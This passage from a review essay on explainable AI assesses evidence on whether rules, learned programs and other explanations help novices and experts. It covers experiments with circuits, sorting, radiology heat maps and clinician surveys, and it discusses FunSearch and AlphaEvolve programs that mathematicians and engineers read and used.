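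People who learned merging first did significantly better at sorting (p = 0.001). The researchers suggest this is because knowing how to merge makes the sorting program shorter. The machine needed three rules to describe sorting if it already had a program for merging, and five if it did not. Memory may also have affected the results, as Ai and colleagues acknowledge. Participants who learned sorting first had the merging lessons between their sorting practice and the final test, so the practice was less fresh in their minds.

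The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting scores. This agrees with the cognitive window, which predicts no benefit because the learned program for merging took no less mental effort to follow than an ordinary person's method. But the result is weak evidence for that prediction, because with about 20 people in each of four groups, the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit.

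They also compared each participant's weighings with those of known sorting algorithms. For each group, they highlighted the method whose use had grown most between practice and test:

| Lessons | Method | Users in practice | Users in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging first, with explanations | Quick sort: divide the fruits into lighter and heavier than a chosen one, and repeat | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
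| Merging first, without explanations | Merge sort: build short ordered rows and merge them | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Sorting first, with explanations | Dictionary sort: find each fruit's place by repeatedly halving the ordered row | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Sorting first, without explanations | Insertion sort: put fruits one by one into an ordered row | 7 of 19 | 18 of 19 |

Ai and colleagues conclude that explanations, combined with learning merging first, led people to adopt an efficient method that also improved their results. But their figures give little reason to credit the explanations for the better results. In that group, answers that resembled quick sort averaged 0.83 out of 1, compared with 0.73 for other answers. In the group that neither received explanations nor learned merging first, the gap was larger: answers that resembled insertion sort averaged 0.88, compared with 0.64 for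 the rest. Still, it is impressive that people with little or no programming background came close to well-known algorithms.

### Finding a fault in a circuit

The most recent of the four experiments used a task closer to an engineer's work. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) taught people to choose the most informative test for finding a fault in a circuit. Each circuit had exactly one faulty gate, which stopped a bulb from lighting. Participants could connect extra power at one of several points and see whether the bulb came on. The best test divides the suspect gates most evenly, because either result then eliminates about half of them.

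The score for a test depends on p, the share of suspects in the smaller group:

score = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With eight suspects, a test that splits them 4–4 scores 1, a 2–6 split scores 0.81 and a 1–7 split scores 0.54. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the best test in each circuit scored 1.

In the earlier experiments, people had turned the learned programs into readable explanations with hand-made templates, which takes expert effort for each new subject. Here, language models did most of this work:

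1. An inductive logic programming system learned how to choose a test, in five stages from one circuit each.
2. Two language models that specialise in code described the learned programs in plain English.
3. A third language model combined the descriptions into one explanation.
4. Three language models acted as judges and rated the results.

The researchers checked the top quarter of the explanations and picked one for each of three lessons. They also wrote their own short explanations for comparison. To explain how to choose a test, they wrote about 40 words telling the reader to pick the test whose smaller group is largest. The language models' version has over 300 words and four named strategies, including a "Circuit Divider" and a "Group Size Calculator".

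The analysis includes 144 of the 150 people recruited online. Forty received no explanations, 62 received the language models' explanations, and 42 received the short expert-written ones. Everyone received visual feedback on their answers during the lessons. They then chose tests in five circuits, five systems of water pipes with a blockage, and five ordered lists containing a hidden number. The pipes and lists showed whether people could transfer the strategy to a new setting.

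The three groups did not differ significantly in circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41), and neither kind of explanation passed the ultra-strong test. The researchers had preregistered this analysis, so its result is the most trustworthy of the trial.

The judges' ratings suggested otherwise. The judges rated the pipeline's explanations above those from a language model working without the code specialists. For the Island Game and merging, they also preferred them to the hand-made templates from the earlier experiments, even though template-based explanations had helped people win the Island Game in two moves. One rejected explanation, which used a method that fails on many circuits, received 8, 6 and 9 out of 10. However, the judges used the short expert-written explanations as reference answers, so the ratings do not directly compare the two kinds of explanation that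 participants read.

In exploratory analyses, Ai and colleagues divided participants by how well they did on their first question. Among the 56 who started well, those with the short explanations did better in circuits than those without any (p = 0.046) and those with the long ones (p = 0.038). Similar differences appeared in the other settings only after further divisions, among people who read slowly in the list setting and people who read quickly in the pipe setting. With so many ways to divide 144 people, some differences would appear by chance. This trial does not establish that the short explanations work, but they are worth testing again with people who start well.

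Ai and colleagues blame the length and complexity of the language models' explanations, which fits the cognitive window. One of the chosen explanations also seems to be wrong. Suppose gate 1 feeds gate 2, gate 3 feeds gate 4, and the bulb needs power from both gates 2 and 4. Connecting power just after gate 2 is an ideal test, because the fault is in gate 1 or 2 if the bulb lights and in gate 3 or 4 if it doesn't. The short explanation gives this split, because it groups the gates whose power must flow through the test point. The long one groups the gates that receive all their power from the test point. No gate does, so the ideal test looks useless. The long explanation works for gates in a single row but not for circuits like this, so participants may have been right to ignore it.

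The language models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones might write shorter and more accurate explanations. A new trial would still have to measure what people learn from those explanations, because the judges' ratings did not predict learning.

### From learners to experts

The participants in these experiments were new to the task, whereas a domain expert already has a method. The engineer might judge nine out of ten machines correctly without help, so a rule could improve her score only slightly. The chemistry experiment found a large effect, but it used an invented field, so nobody had prior knowledge to draw on or a reason to disagree with the rule. Experts can learn from machines, as the chess grandmasters did, but these four experiments don't show how often.

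The rules also came directly from examples, not from a trained network, and they were correct for the simplified test problems. By contrast, a trainee who learned the extracted machine-fault rule perfectly would still misjudge 12% of the machines. If she learned it so well that she stopped looking at the bearings, she might make new mistakes.

The measure would work for experts and extracted rules if the comparison group instead did the job in its usual way, since an experienced engineer wouldn't normally prepare for it by studying 20 records.

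## Experiments in which experts decide with an explanation

Researchers can test an explanation by giving experts realistic cases and recording what they decide. To isolate the explanation's effect, researchers have to compare experts who see the prediction and the explanation with experts who see only the prediction. If an engineer who sees both a network's alarm and a rule extracted from the network does better than one who sees neither, the alarm alone could account for the whole gain.

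Even then, a rise in accuracy doesn't show how the explanation helped. Suppose an engineer judges 100 machines, and the network is right about 90 of them:

| Invented example | Follows the network when it is right | Overrules it when it is wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the prediction | 80 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 84 |
| Also sees explanation A | 86 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 93 |
| Also sees explanation B | 90 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 91 |

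Explanation A helps her tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Explanation B mostly makes her more likely to agree, which improves her decisions only because the network is usually right. If the network were right about only 60 machines and she followed and overruled it at the same rates as before, she would make about 69 correct decisions without an explanation and 64 with B. A good experiment therefore includes enough cases in which the AI is wrong and has separate results for them.

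### Rules shown to clinicians

Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024), in *From explanation to intervention*, extracted rules from image networks used in radiology and let clinicians edit them. Each literal in a rule refers to a kernel, a small filter in the network that responds to some visual pattern. A literal such as "kernel 12 is active" means nothing to a radiologist, so the researchers showed which regions of the X-rays activate the kernel and related it to radiomics, a set of standard measurements of texture, shape and brightness. Clinicians could then add or remove kernels and see how the edited rules performed.

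Removing the kernels that had no clinical meaning did not affect the model's performance. The clinicians used the explanation to correct the model, rather than only rating it. But the experiment measured the model's performance, not the clinicians' decisions about patients. It also doesn't show whether the correction was useful. If a network had learned to recognise marks left by one hospital's scanner, removing the kernel that detects them might make no difference on that hospital's images but a large difference elsewhere. Testing the model with and without the removed kernels on another hospital's X-rays would be more informative.

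Time is another obstacle. In a survey that Ngan and colleagues cite, 82% of radiologists who used AI to help interpret images considered its results reliable, but only 25% said it reduced their workload. Radiologists who save little time with AI may not want to spend extra time inspecting kernels.

Another study, of a rule-based model for breast cancer care, measured only opinions. In *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval*, Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues (2025) started from 301 rules that predict a patient's risk of lymphoedema, a swelling of the arm that can follow radiotherapy. The rules come from a group of small neural networks, and several can apply to the same patient. The researchers suspected that doctors would struggle with the rules, so they grouped related inputs into factors, such as "smoking" or "type of radiotherapy", and scored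 each factor by its role in the rules that applied.

Thirty people then compared the raw rules with a radar chart and a ranked list of factors for four realistic patients. Some worked in AI, and others were health professionals, clinical researchers or caregivers. They rated each display on five-point scales for interpretability and usefulness. The raw rules scored significantly lower on both (p = 0.001), and the ratings from people who worked in AI did not differ significantly from the others' ratings.

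This is discouraging for anyone who expects experts to read extracted rules as they are, but the displays that people preferred leave out information a doctor would need. The example list gives "never smoker" a weight of 77% but doesn't show whether never having smoked raises or lowers the predicted risk. It also omits the thresholds.

The scores can be misleading too. They adapt a measure from search engines called tf-idf, which gives a low value to words that appear in nearly every document. Umbrico and colleagues treat rules as documents and factors as words, then reverse the result so that common factors rank highest. Suppose seven rules fire, all equally long and with equal coverage, and a factor appears at most once in each. Before the reversal, a factor that appears in k rules has a score proportional to k × ln(7/k):

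| Rules that mention the factor | k × ln(7/k) | Rank after the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.68 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.24 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.54 | 7 |
| 2 | 2.51 | 6 |
| 1 | 1.95 | 4 |

A factor that appears in only one rule therefore ranks above one that appears in four. People rating how clear a list looks are unlikely to notice this, so their ratings can't establish Umbrico and colleagues' conclusion that careful simplification "does not undermine content accuracy".

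Rules did better in *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), which compares explanation formats for Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses past results to suggest what to try next. Every format reduced participants' reported mental effort. Among those who saw rules, average self-rated performance rose from 33.8 to 53.1 out of 100, and frustration fell from 49.5 to 40.4. These figures are again self-reported, and practice may account for part of the change because participants first completed a round without explanations.

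### Experts' decisions with other kinds of explanation

The best evidence that explanations can improve experts' decisions comes from experiments with heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner et al., 2024) tested heat maps with factory workers who inspected products and radiologists who looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. The comparison groups saw the AI's predictions without heat maps.

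Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) report in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that radiologists with heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate. Experts with heat maps were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, which is the pattern of explanation A. In a follow-up experiment, heat maps made non-experts more precise at spotting defective electronic products, meaning that a larger share of the products they rejected were defective. Heat maps did not significantly change the time participants took per product image, which was about 4.5 seconds with them and 4.6 without.

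A rule may not help in the way a heat map does. A heat map shows a radiologist where to look. If it marks a lesion she had missed, she can then see it. If it marks the edge of the picture, she has a reason to doubt the prediction. The machine-fault rule refers to vibration and temperature, which the engineer can probably already see on her screen. It would give her something new to check only if, for example, she knew that a sensor was faulty.

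*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of experiments with heat maps, found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while the properties of the explanations had surprisingly little effect.

A British pilot had mixed and more worrying results. In *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*, Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues (2025) describe how an expert group convened by the country's medicines regulator examined explanations from LIME, a method that makes small changes to a case and lists the inputs that most affect the prediction. In the pilot, clinicians made diagnoses with explanations of individual predictions. Their diagnostic accuracy and their trust in the AI increased overall, but Alattal and colleagues warn that the clinicians relied too heavily on its suggestions. An explanation like B could have both effects, because it raises accuracy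 by making people agree more often with a model that is usually right.

Chess is an example of experts learning from an explanation and not just consulting it. Schut and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a chess program that plays better than any human. They looked for concept vectors, which are directions in the network's internal activity that correspond to patterns on the board, and found concepts that were new to human players. Orgad and colleagues say that grandmasters can learn from these concepts and that the work is concrete and well validated.

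This result matters for the streetlight objection, the worry that researchers who accept only familiar concepts will miss whatever else a model has learned, because it shows that a model's unfamiliar concepts can be worth teaching to top experts. But a concept vector is neither a rule nor a program, and few fields are as favourable as chess. AlphaZero's concepts are probably good ones, because it plays so much better than the experts being taught. The factory's network, by contrast, is wrong about 9% of machines, and an experienced engineer may well be better than it at some kinds of fault.

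### How much explanations add on average

Orgad and colleagues support their claim that explanations do not reliably help by citing an experiment with non-experts. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people online to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Most participants also saw an explanation of the suggestion as highlighting, text or a bar chart, while 72 saw none.

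This two-step procedure is useful for studying actionability because it records whether people change their decisions. Accuracy rose from 65.5% on the first choice to 72.3% on the final one. But these figures combine participants with and without explanations, so they don't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the AI's suggestions. The AI alone was correct for 11 of the 15 students (73%), so people's final decisions were no more accurate than the AI's.

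Spillner and colleagues were more surprised by how little attention participants gave the AI's advice. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on it. The researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation, and 87% of the participants who saw it did not follow it. This figure overstates the inattention, because the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Participants generally took about half as long over the final decision when the AI agreed with them. This fits *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, in which practitioners said that explanations become critical when the model and the decision-maker disagree.

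A much broader analysis gives stronger support to the claim by Orgad and colleagues. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles. All of them measured how often people made the right choice between two options. Haag expresses the effects in standard deviations, which measure how much scores vary between people:

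| People who saw predictions and explanations, compared with | Participants | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with no AI support | About 4,600 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| People who saw only predictions | About 7,700 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| People who saw only predictions, without the studies at high risk of bias | Fewer | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the prediction raises them by about 5 points and the explanation adds about 1, so most of the benefit comes from the prediction. The explanation's effect may be even smaller, because the studies most prone to bias reported the largest effects. The roughly 17 most careful studies, taken alone, show no significant benefit from explanations.

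Effects varied somewhat around the average. In an investment experiment that Haag cites, explanations changed how people weighed information and sometimes made their decisions worse. The effects of different types of explanation did not differ significantly, but the analysis provides little evidence about rules. The type closest to a rule is the anchor, which describes changes to a case that leave the prediction the same. An anchor for the factory might be "as long as the machine is hot and shaking, the network predicts a fault, whatever the other readings". Haag groups anchors with counterfactuals, which describe changes that would alter the prediction. The average effect for this group was −0.02, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.21, so the data are compatible with moderate harm or moderate benefit.

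Haag did not analyse experts separately. The analysis also excludes experiments that gave explanations only after a task, to help people with later tasks, so it provides no evidence on whether experts can learn from explanations as the grandmasters did. Its main lesson for rule extraction is that nobody should assume a benefit without measuring it, though the results for radiologists show that a benefit is possible.

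### What clinicians prefer

It is much easier to ask clinicians which explanation they like than to measure their decisions. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 American clinicians, 25 of whom were nurses and three physicians. The participants saw predictions of whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital, which a language model had made from admission notes. Each prediction came with one of four kinds of explanation:

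| Explanation | How it works | Clinicians' response |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | GPT-4 reads the note and lists reasons for and against the predicted outcome | First choice of 15 |
| LIME | Highlights the words that most affect the prediction | First choice of 12 |
| Similar patients | Shows the three most similar past patients with the predicted outcome | Helped with trust, but least preferred for real clinical use |
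| Attention | Highlights the words to which the model gives most weight internally | First choice of nobody |

The most popular explanations came from GPT-4, which had no access to the computations of the model that made the predictions. It could suggest why a patient might die, but not how that model had reached its prediction. The attention highlights, which included words such as "of" and "with", came directly from the model, and 21 clinicians complained that they were not relevant enough.

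A clinician may reasonably prefer sensible medical reasons to a list of prepositions, but that preference shows only that the text reads well. Hou and Wang had left out examples with obvious mistakes, and the clinicians did not have to decide anything. If the model had relied on something irrelevant, GPT-4's sensible reasons would have hidden it.

Spillner and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca and colleagues (2020) in which people's opinions of an explanation did not predict how well they would decide with it. Results from simplified tasks did not predict results from the real task either.

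Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues report that most studies of explanations in general measure understanding, trust and performance. Their review of healthcare studies included 82 papers, but it also admitted studies of patients and studies that measured only satisfaction or preference, so probably fewer than 82 measured professionals' decisions. It excluded another 39 papers because the researchers created an explanation but did not evaluate it.

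### Does an explanation have to copy the model's reasoning?

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation made after training can be useful if it does not reflect how the model works. Rudin argues that any explanation made after training must be wrong in places, because a perfectly faithful one could replace the model. An expert who relies on it may be misled, so Rudin wants people to make high-stakes decisions with models that are readable from the start.

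Other critics think these explanations give doctors a false sense of understanding. Hatherley and colleagues summarise some of the evidence on their side:

- Some methods produced reassuring explanations even for models that nobody had trained.
- People reported similar levels of trust when an "explanation" contained no information.
- Explanations sometimes made people more inclined to accept automated advice without checking it.
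- In some cases, people and AI performed worse together with explanations than without them.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations made after training are approximations, but think they can still be useful. Human experts often can't describe how they reached a judgement, yet others rely on their explanations. Hatherley and colleagues cite the radiology experiment, in which heat maps helped people tell right outputs from wrong ones, and an experiment by Wang and Yin (2021), in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change if its inputs changed. A doctor who can predict such changes is better able to judge how much weight to give the model.

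The comparison with human experts works for some purposes and not others. Suppose a colleague tells the engineer that a machine will fail because it is running hot, when he actually recognised the sound. She can check the temperature and decide whether heat is enough reason to stop the machine. But if she wants to know whether his judgement is biased, a reason he made up afterwards will mislead her. Similarly, an extracted rule could help her decide about a machine and still mislead her about how the network works. Wang and Yin's result also depends on a kind of faithfulness, because an explanation can help people predict a model's outputs only if it matches those outputs reasonably well.

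In the original machine-fault example, the rule can both help and mislead the engineer. The network is wrong more often when the rule disagrees with it, so by inspecting the 6% of machines on which they disagree, she can catch 15 of the network's 90 errors. This is possible because the rule doesn't copy the network perfectly. But in the other 75 errors the rule agrees with the network, so she sees a wrong prediction with a plausible reason for it. Whether the rule helps overall depends on how much more she trusts the network in those cases, which only an experiment can measure.

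The radiology experiment refutes the strongest criticism, that approximate explanations can't help experts, but it doesn't refute Rudin's recommendation. To test that recommendation, researchers would have to compare experts who use a black-box model and an explanation with experts who use a readable model. Haag notes that most existing studies use explanations made after training, and suggests this comparison for future work.

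In some applications, a readable model may be just as accurate. Alattal and colleagues trained three models to predict heart attacks from artificial patient records. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors, did at least as well as the neural network on all four reported measures. For example, it detected 78% of heart attacks, compared with 75% for the network. There was therefore no reason to use the network on those data, or to explain it. But a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is harder to read, did better than both and detected 83%.

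The missing experiment for the factory would compare three groups of engineers. The first would see only the network's predictions, the second would see the predictions with the extracted rule, and the third would use a readable model learned directly from the machine records. If the third group did as well as the second, the factory could do without the network. If the second did better, the approximate rule would be worth using, provided that the second group also caught at least as many of the network's mistakes as the first.

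## Learned programs and rules in scientific and practical use

Scientists, hospitals and companies have used learned programs and rules without waiting for such an experiment. Their reports have an advantage over most experiments because they involve real decisions. To judge a case, a reader needs to know who read the model, what they changed because of it and what happened afterwards, but most reports leave out at least one of these.

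### Programs that imitate an annotator

Neuroscientists who study social behaviour often film mice and label each frame, for example as "aggression" or "no aggression". Experts label the same behaviour differently, which makes results hard to reproduce. In *Interpreting Expert Annotation Differences in Animal Behavior*, Tjandrasuwita, Sun and colleagues (2021) tried to express each expert's labelling habits as a short program. They learned separate programs for each of nine experts, who had independently labelled the same ten videos of a mouse meeting an intruder.

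They designed a small language for this with the help of neuroscientists. The search looks for the program with the lowest sum of two costs:

(α*, θ*) = argmin [s(α) + ζ(α, θ)]

Here α is the program's structure and θ the numbers in it. The structural cost s(α) adds a fixed amount for each rule of the language that the program uses. The prediction error ζ is the share of frames that the program labels differently from the expert. Suppose each rule adds 0.01. A program with three rules that mislabels 12% of frames has a total cost of 0.15, while one with eight rules that mislabels 9% has a total cost of 0.17, so the search selects the shorter program.

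Nobody can try every structure, so the researchers used an existing search method called NEAR:

1. Start with an empty program and list the possible ways to begin it.
2. Put a neural network in each gap and train it. The network is more flexible than the code that will replace it, so the result is an optimistic estimate of how good the finished program could be.
3. Extend the most promising program, and drop any whose optimistic estimate is worse than a finished program already found.

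A finished program takes one measurement, such as speed, from five seconds before the frame to five seconds after it. It adds up the values, giving each moment a weight from a smooth wave:

weight(x) = exp(−½ (wx/s)²) · cos(wx)

The position x runs from −π (five seconds before the frame) to π (five seconds after). With w = 1 and s = 2, the weight is 1 at the frame, 0 at two and a half seconds away and −0.29 at five seconds away. Applied to speed, this filter responds more to a sudden burst than to running that lasts the whole ten seconds. The values of w and s can differ before and after the frame, so a program can also represent someone who relies mostly on what happened before it.

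Programs that summed two filters best matched the experts' labels of whether the mice were interacting. For aggression, a decision tree did about as well, even with a single split.

The filters show which measurements an annotator's labels follow, and over which seconds. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues plotted the filters for two annotators of aggression side by side, but they did not describe the difference in words or report that anyone changed how they label. They also added the filters to Bento, software that neuroscientists use to view behaviour data. Experts found the programs readable, though experts had also helped design the language they are written in. The obvious next step is to test whether annotators agree more after seeing each other's programs.

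Here the annotator takes the place of the black box, so a program's match with the labels is a kind of fidelity. As with a black box, a program can match the output without using the same features. It might predict an annotator's labels from speed when the annotator looks at posture. The researchers could check this by asking the annotators or by showing them clips that differ only in speed.

### One learned program in place of ten

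Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Neurosymbolic Encoders*, learned programs from mouse videos without any labels. Each program sorts short clips into two groups, while a neural network records whatever else is in the clip. One of the programs amounts to this:

IF the average over the clip of (−6.3 × speed − 8.3) × (0.04 × distance − 9.1) is above −7 THEN group A, ELSE group B

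Speed refers to the resident mouse, and distance is measured from its nose to the intruder's tail. The first bracket is always negative. The second is negative when the distance is below about 228 units, so the product is positive when the mice are close and negative when they are far apart. Speed barely changes the boundary, so for most purposes the program just checks whether the mice are close together. If speed and distance stay constant during a clip, the boundary is at about 249 units for a motionless mouse and approaches 228 for a fast one.

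A behavioural neuroscientist examined the groups. One program gave two groups, which corresponded to "interacting" and "not interacting", and the neuroscientist correctly noted that distance separated them. Two programs together gave four groups, one of which the neuroscientist recognised as tail sniffing. Three programs gave eight groups, which were harder to interpret, although some matched familiar behaviour such as face-to-face sniffing.

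Zhan and colleagues then used a learned program to help train a behaviour classifier. In the existing method, experts write programs that compute useful facts about the mice, and a network is trained on these facts before any labelled frames. One learned program helped the network about as much as ten expert-written ones. This could save experts a good deal of work, but they still had to choose the eight to ten measurements in the language. The match between the groups and human labels varied with these choices, from 0.33 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1 across languages from three experts. The best method without programs scored 0.12. On basketball data, programs brought little or no improvement.

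The comparison with ten expert-written programs is good evidence that a learned program can be useful. It provides little evidence about whether the program works as an explanation, because the network could use the program without anyone understanding it.

### Mathematicians read a program

The clearest case of experts acting on a learned program comes from mathematics. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues describe FunSearch, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, and apply it to cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points on a grid with three positions along each dimension, chosen so that no three points lie on a line. Lines can wrap around the edges of the grid. In two dimensions, a cap set can contain at most four of the nine points. Mathematicians knew the exact maximum only for up to six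 dimensions.

FunSearch looks for a program that builds a large cap set:

1. The researchers write code that adds points one at a time, in order of priority, and skips any point that would complete a line. The function that sets the priorities starts out trivial.
2. A language model receives two of the better versions of this function and writes a new one.
3. The computer runs the new version and counts the points in the resulting set.
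4. Valid versions go into a database, and the cycle repeats, for about a million attempts in total.

In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. The researchers read the function and saw that it checked whether entries at mirrored positions were equal. They used this idea to simplify the construction by hand into four blocks of 128 points each.

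Reading a second program did more. This one built an admissible set, a recipe for combining small cap sets into large ones. Each element has 12 entries, and the code kept comparing entry i with entries i − 4 and i − 8. Counting back in fours from entry 0 leads to entry 8, then 4, then 0 again, so the program treats these three as a group. The other nine entries form three similar groups. The researchers checked the set and found that rotating the three entries within any group leaves it unchanged. (This symmetry belongs to the mathematical object and has nothing to do with symmetry as a test of interpretability.)

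They then told FunSearch to search only for sets with this kind of symmetry. With 12 entries there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible elements, but the rotations sort them into 14,641 families, and a symmetric set includes or excludes each family as a whole. The smaller search made longer elements feasible. The table gives the resulting lower bounds on the capacity, which measures how fast the largest cap sets grow as dimensions are added:

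| Source of the bound | Entries per element | Capacity is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Previous record | 11 | 2.2180 |
| FunSearch, before anyone noticed the symmetry | 12 | 2.2184 |
| FunSearch, symmetric sets only | 15 | 2.2194 |
| FunSearch, symmetric sets only | 24 | 2.2202 |

Most of the total gain, 0.0018 of 0.0022, came after the researchers read the program. The result was the largest improvement in 20 years but is still far from the known upper limit of 2.756.

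Unlike most reports, this case includes a record of the readers, their insight, the change they made and the result, and anyone can check the final set by computer. But conditions were unusually good, because one of the readers, Jordan Ellenberg, had helped to prove the upper limit, and a computer could score each attempt exactly. By contrast, a maintenance engineer who narrows a search after reading a program has to wait for machines to break down before she knows whether she was right.

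FunSearch also produced short programs for bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few containers as possible when they arrive one at a time. The usual rule, "best fit", puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. One FunSearch program does this only if the fit is tight. It gives every bin a score of:

1,000 − space × gap

Space is the room in the bin before the item goes in, and gap is the room left afterwards. For the best-fit bin, it multiplies the score by the item's size and subtracts gap⁴. Take an item of size 50, and a roomy bin with 120 units of space, which scores −7,400:

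| Space in the best-fit bin | Gap | Its score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 400 × 50 − 10⁴ = 10,000 | Best-fit bin |
| 80 | 30 | −1,400 × 50 − 30⁴ = −880,000 | Roomy bin |

The formula looks arbitrary, but a warehouse manager could use the idea behind it, which is to avoid leaving small gaps that nothing will fill. On one set of simulated problems with 100,000 items, a FunSearch program used 0.03% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for best fit. Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested these programs only on benchmark and simulated data, so their results do not show what a real warehouse would save.

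### A scheduling rule in Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, produced a similar rule that did go into use. Google's data centres have to assign a constant stream of computing jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of processor capacity can't accept more jobs, so its remaining memory goes to waste.

AlphaEvolve started from the rule that Google was already using and found a replacement. For each machine that can take a job, let c be the share of its free processor capacity that the job needs, and m the share of its free memory. The score is:

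−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The job goes to the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 8 GB of memory:

| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.00 |
| B | 5 | 40 GB | 0.8 | 0.2 | −5.25 |

The rule picks machine A. An engineer can work out from one line of code that the first two terms favour machines with plenty of room and the last two penalise a job that uses up one resource much faster than the other.

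Google's engineers tested the rule in a simulator, on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not used, and then introduced it in all of Google's data centres. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in production for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The engineers preferred the rule to a deep reinforcement learning approach because it performed better and because people could read it, debug it and predict its behaviour.

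Readability was one reason for a large practical decision, though we can't tell from the report how much it contributed. The 0.7% measures how well the rule schedules jobs, and an unreadable model that scheduled them equally well would have recovered just as much. The engineers used the rule instead of a black box, so it didn't need to explain one. The company produced the figure itself, but based it on measurements taken after the rule went live as well as on simulation.

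By May 2026 the list of uses was much longer. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) mentions chip design, databases, DNA sequencing and delivery routes, where the logistics company FM Logistic saves over 15,000 kilometres a year. These results come from running the code, and for most of them Google DeepMind doesn't say whether anyone learned something by reading it. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, describes one circuit as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation of Google's AI chips. Engineers can verify that a circuit works without finding it intuitive, so a strange design can be just as useful to them.

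### Whether experts still read the programs

The programs have also become longer. FunSearch evolved functions of up to 10 or 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can evolve files of several hundred lines. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports results from trying AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems.

In search mode, each program looks for a good solution within a time limit, and later programs improve on what earlier ones found. The team used this mode when they didn't need a readable program, and they say the programs it produces are not easy to interpret. Mathematicians study the solutions instead, and one solution led to a new paper by Terence Tao, a member of the team.

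In generaliser mode, a single program has to work for problems of every size, so it must contain some general idea. The team found that showing AlphaEvolve only the solutions to small cases encouraged simpler and more general programs. One such program constructed Nikodym sets. Every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and mathematicians want the set to be as small as possible. AlphaEvolve's construction used complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse. As in FunSearch, the experts used the program as a starting point. They replaced the surfaces with simpler ones, added ideas from probability and obtained a better result than either AlphaEvolve's or the previous record.

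For a related problem, AlphaEvolve's program went first to another AI system, Google's Deep Think, which proved that the construction worked and derived a formula for its size. A third system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into one that a computer could check. In four dimensions the proofs were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

Expertise also helped before there was a program to read, because AlphaEvolve always did better when a specialist in the problem wrote its instructions. In one test, it found only mediocre Nikodym sets until the team told it that a much smaller size was possible. It soon found better sets and eventually reached that size.

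The number of programs can also be an obstacle. For *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight engineers and graduate students who regularly work on optimisation problems and could read code well. Each explored 50 programs from one run of a system similar to AlphaEvolve, and they felt overwhelmed. They couldn't tell from the code and scores what idea each program used. One of the paper's co-authors, a doctoral student with six years of competitive programming experience, routinely pasted the code into ChatGPT and asked what the idea was.

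Liang and colleagues built an interface that summarises the programs in words and lets people suggest changes, combine programs or ban unpromising ones. Twelve people, three of whom had taken part in the interviews, compared it with the existing interface:

| Average rating from 1 to 7 | Existing interface | EvoMaestro |
|---|---|---|
| How well it helped them understand the programs | 4.65 | 6.20 |
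| How easy and effective it was to use | 4.61 | 6.31 |

Participants gave their highest rating, 6.42, to a chat feature in which a language model explains the code. These ratings are encouraging, but they don't show that participants understood the programs correctly or that their interventions improved the programs. Liang and colleagues warn that the explanations may be plausible but wrong, and that experts may miss the errors, especially outside their own field. An engineer who reads such an explanation is again relying on one whose fidelity she doesn't know, but she can check any claim that matters to her decision against the code.

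The participants were also much more comfortable with code than most domain experts are. A physician or biologist may know their field just as well but be unable to read Python. Liang and colleagues leave interfaces for such experts to future work.

### Programs as hypotheses about behaviour

In psychology and neuroscience, a readable program can itself be the scientific result. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) adapted FunSearch to write programs that predict the choices of people and animals as they learn. In one task, a rat repeatedly chooses between two options whose chances of a reward drift over time, and the program might describe how the rat updates its estimate of each option. The researchers treat the programs as hypotheses about how people and animals learn, and the programs predicted choices better than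 the leading models written by experts.

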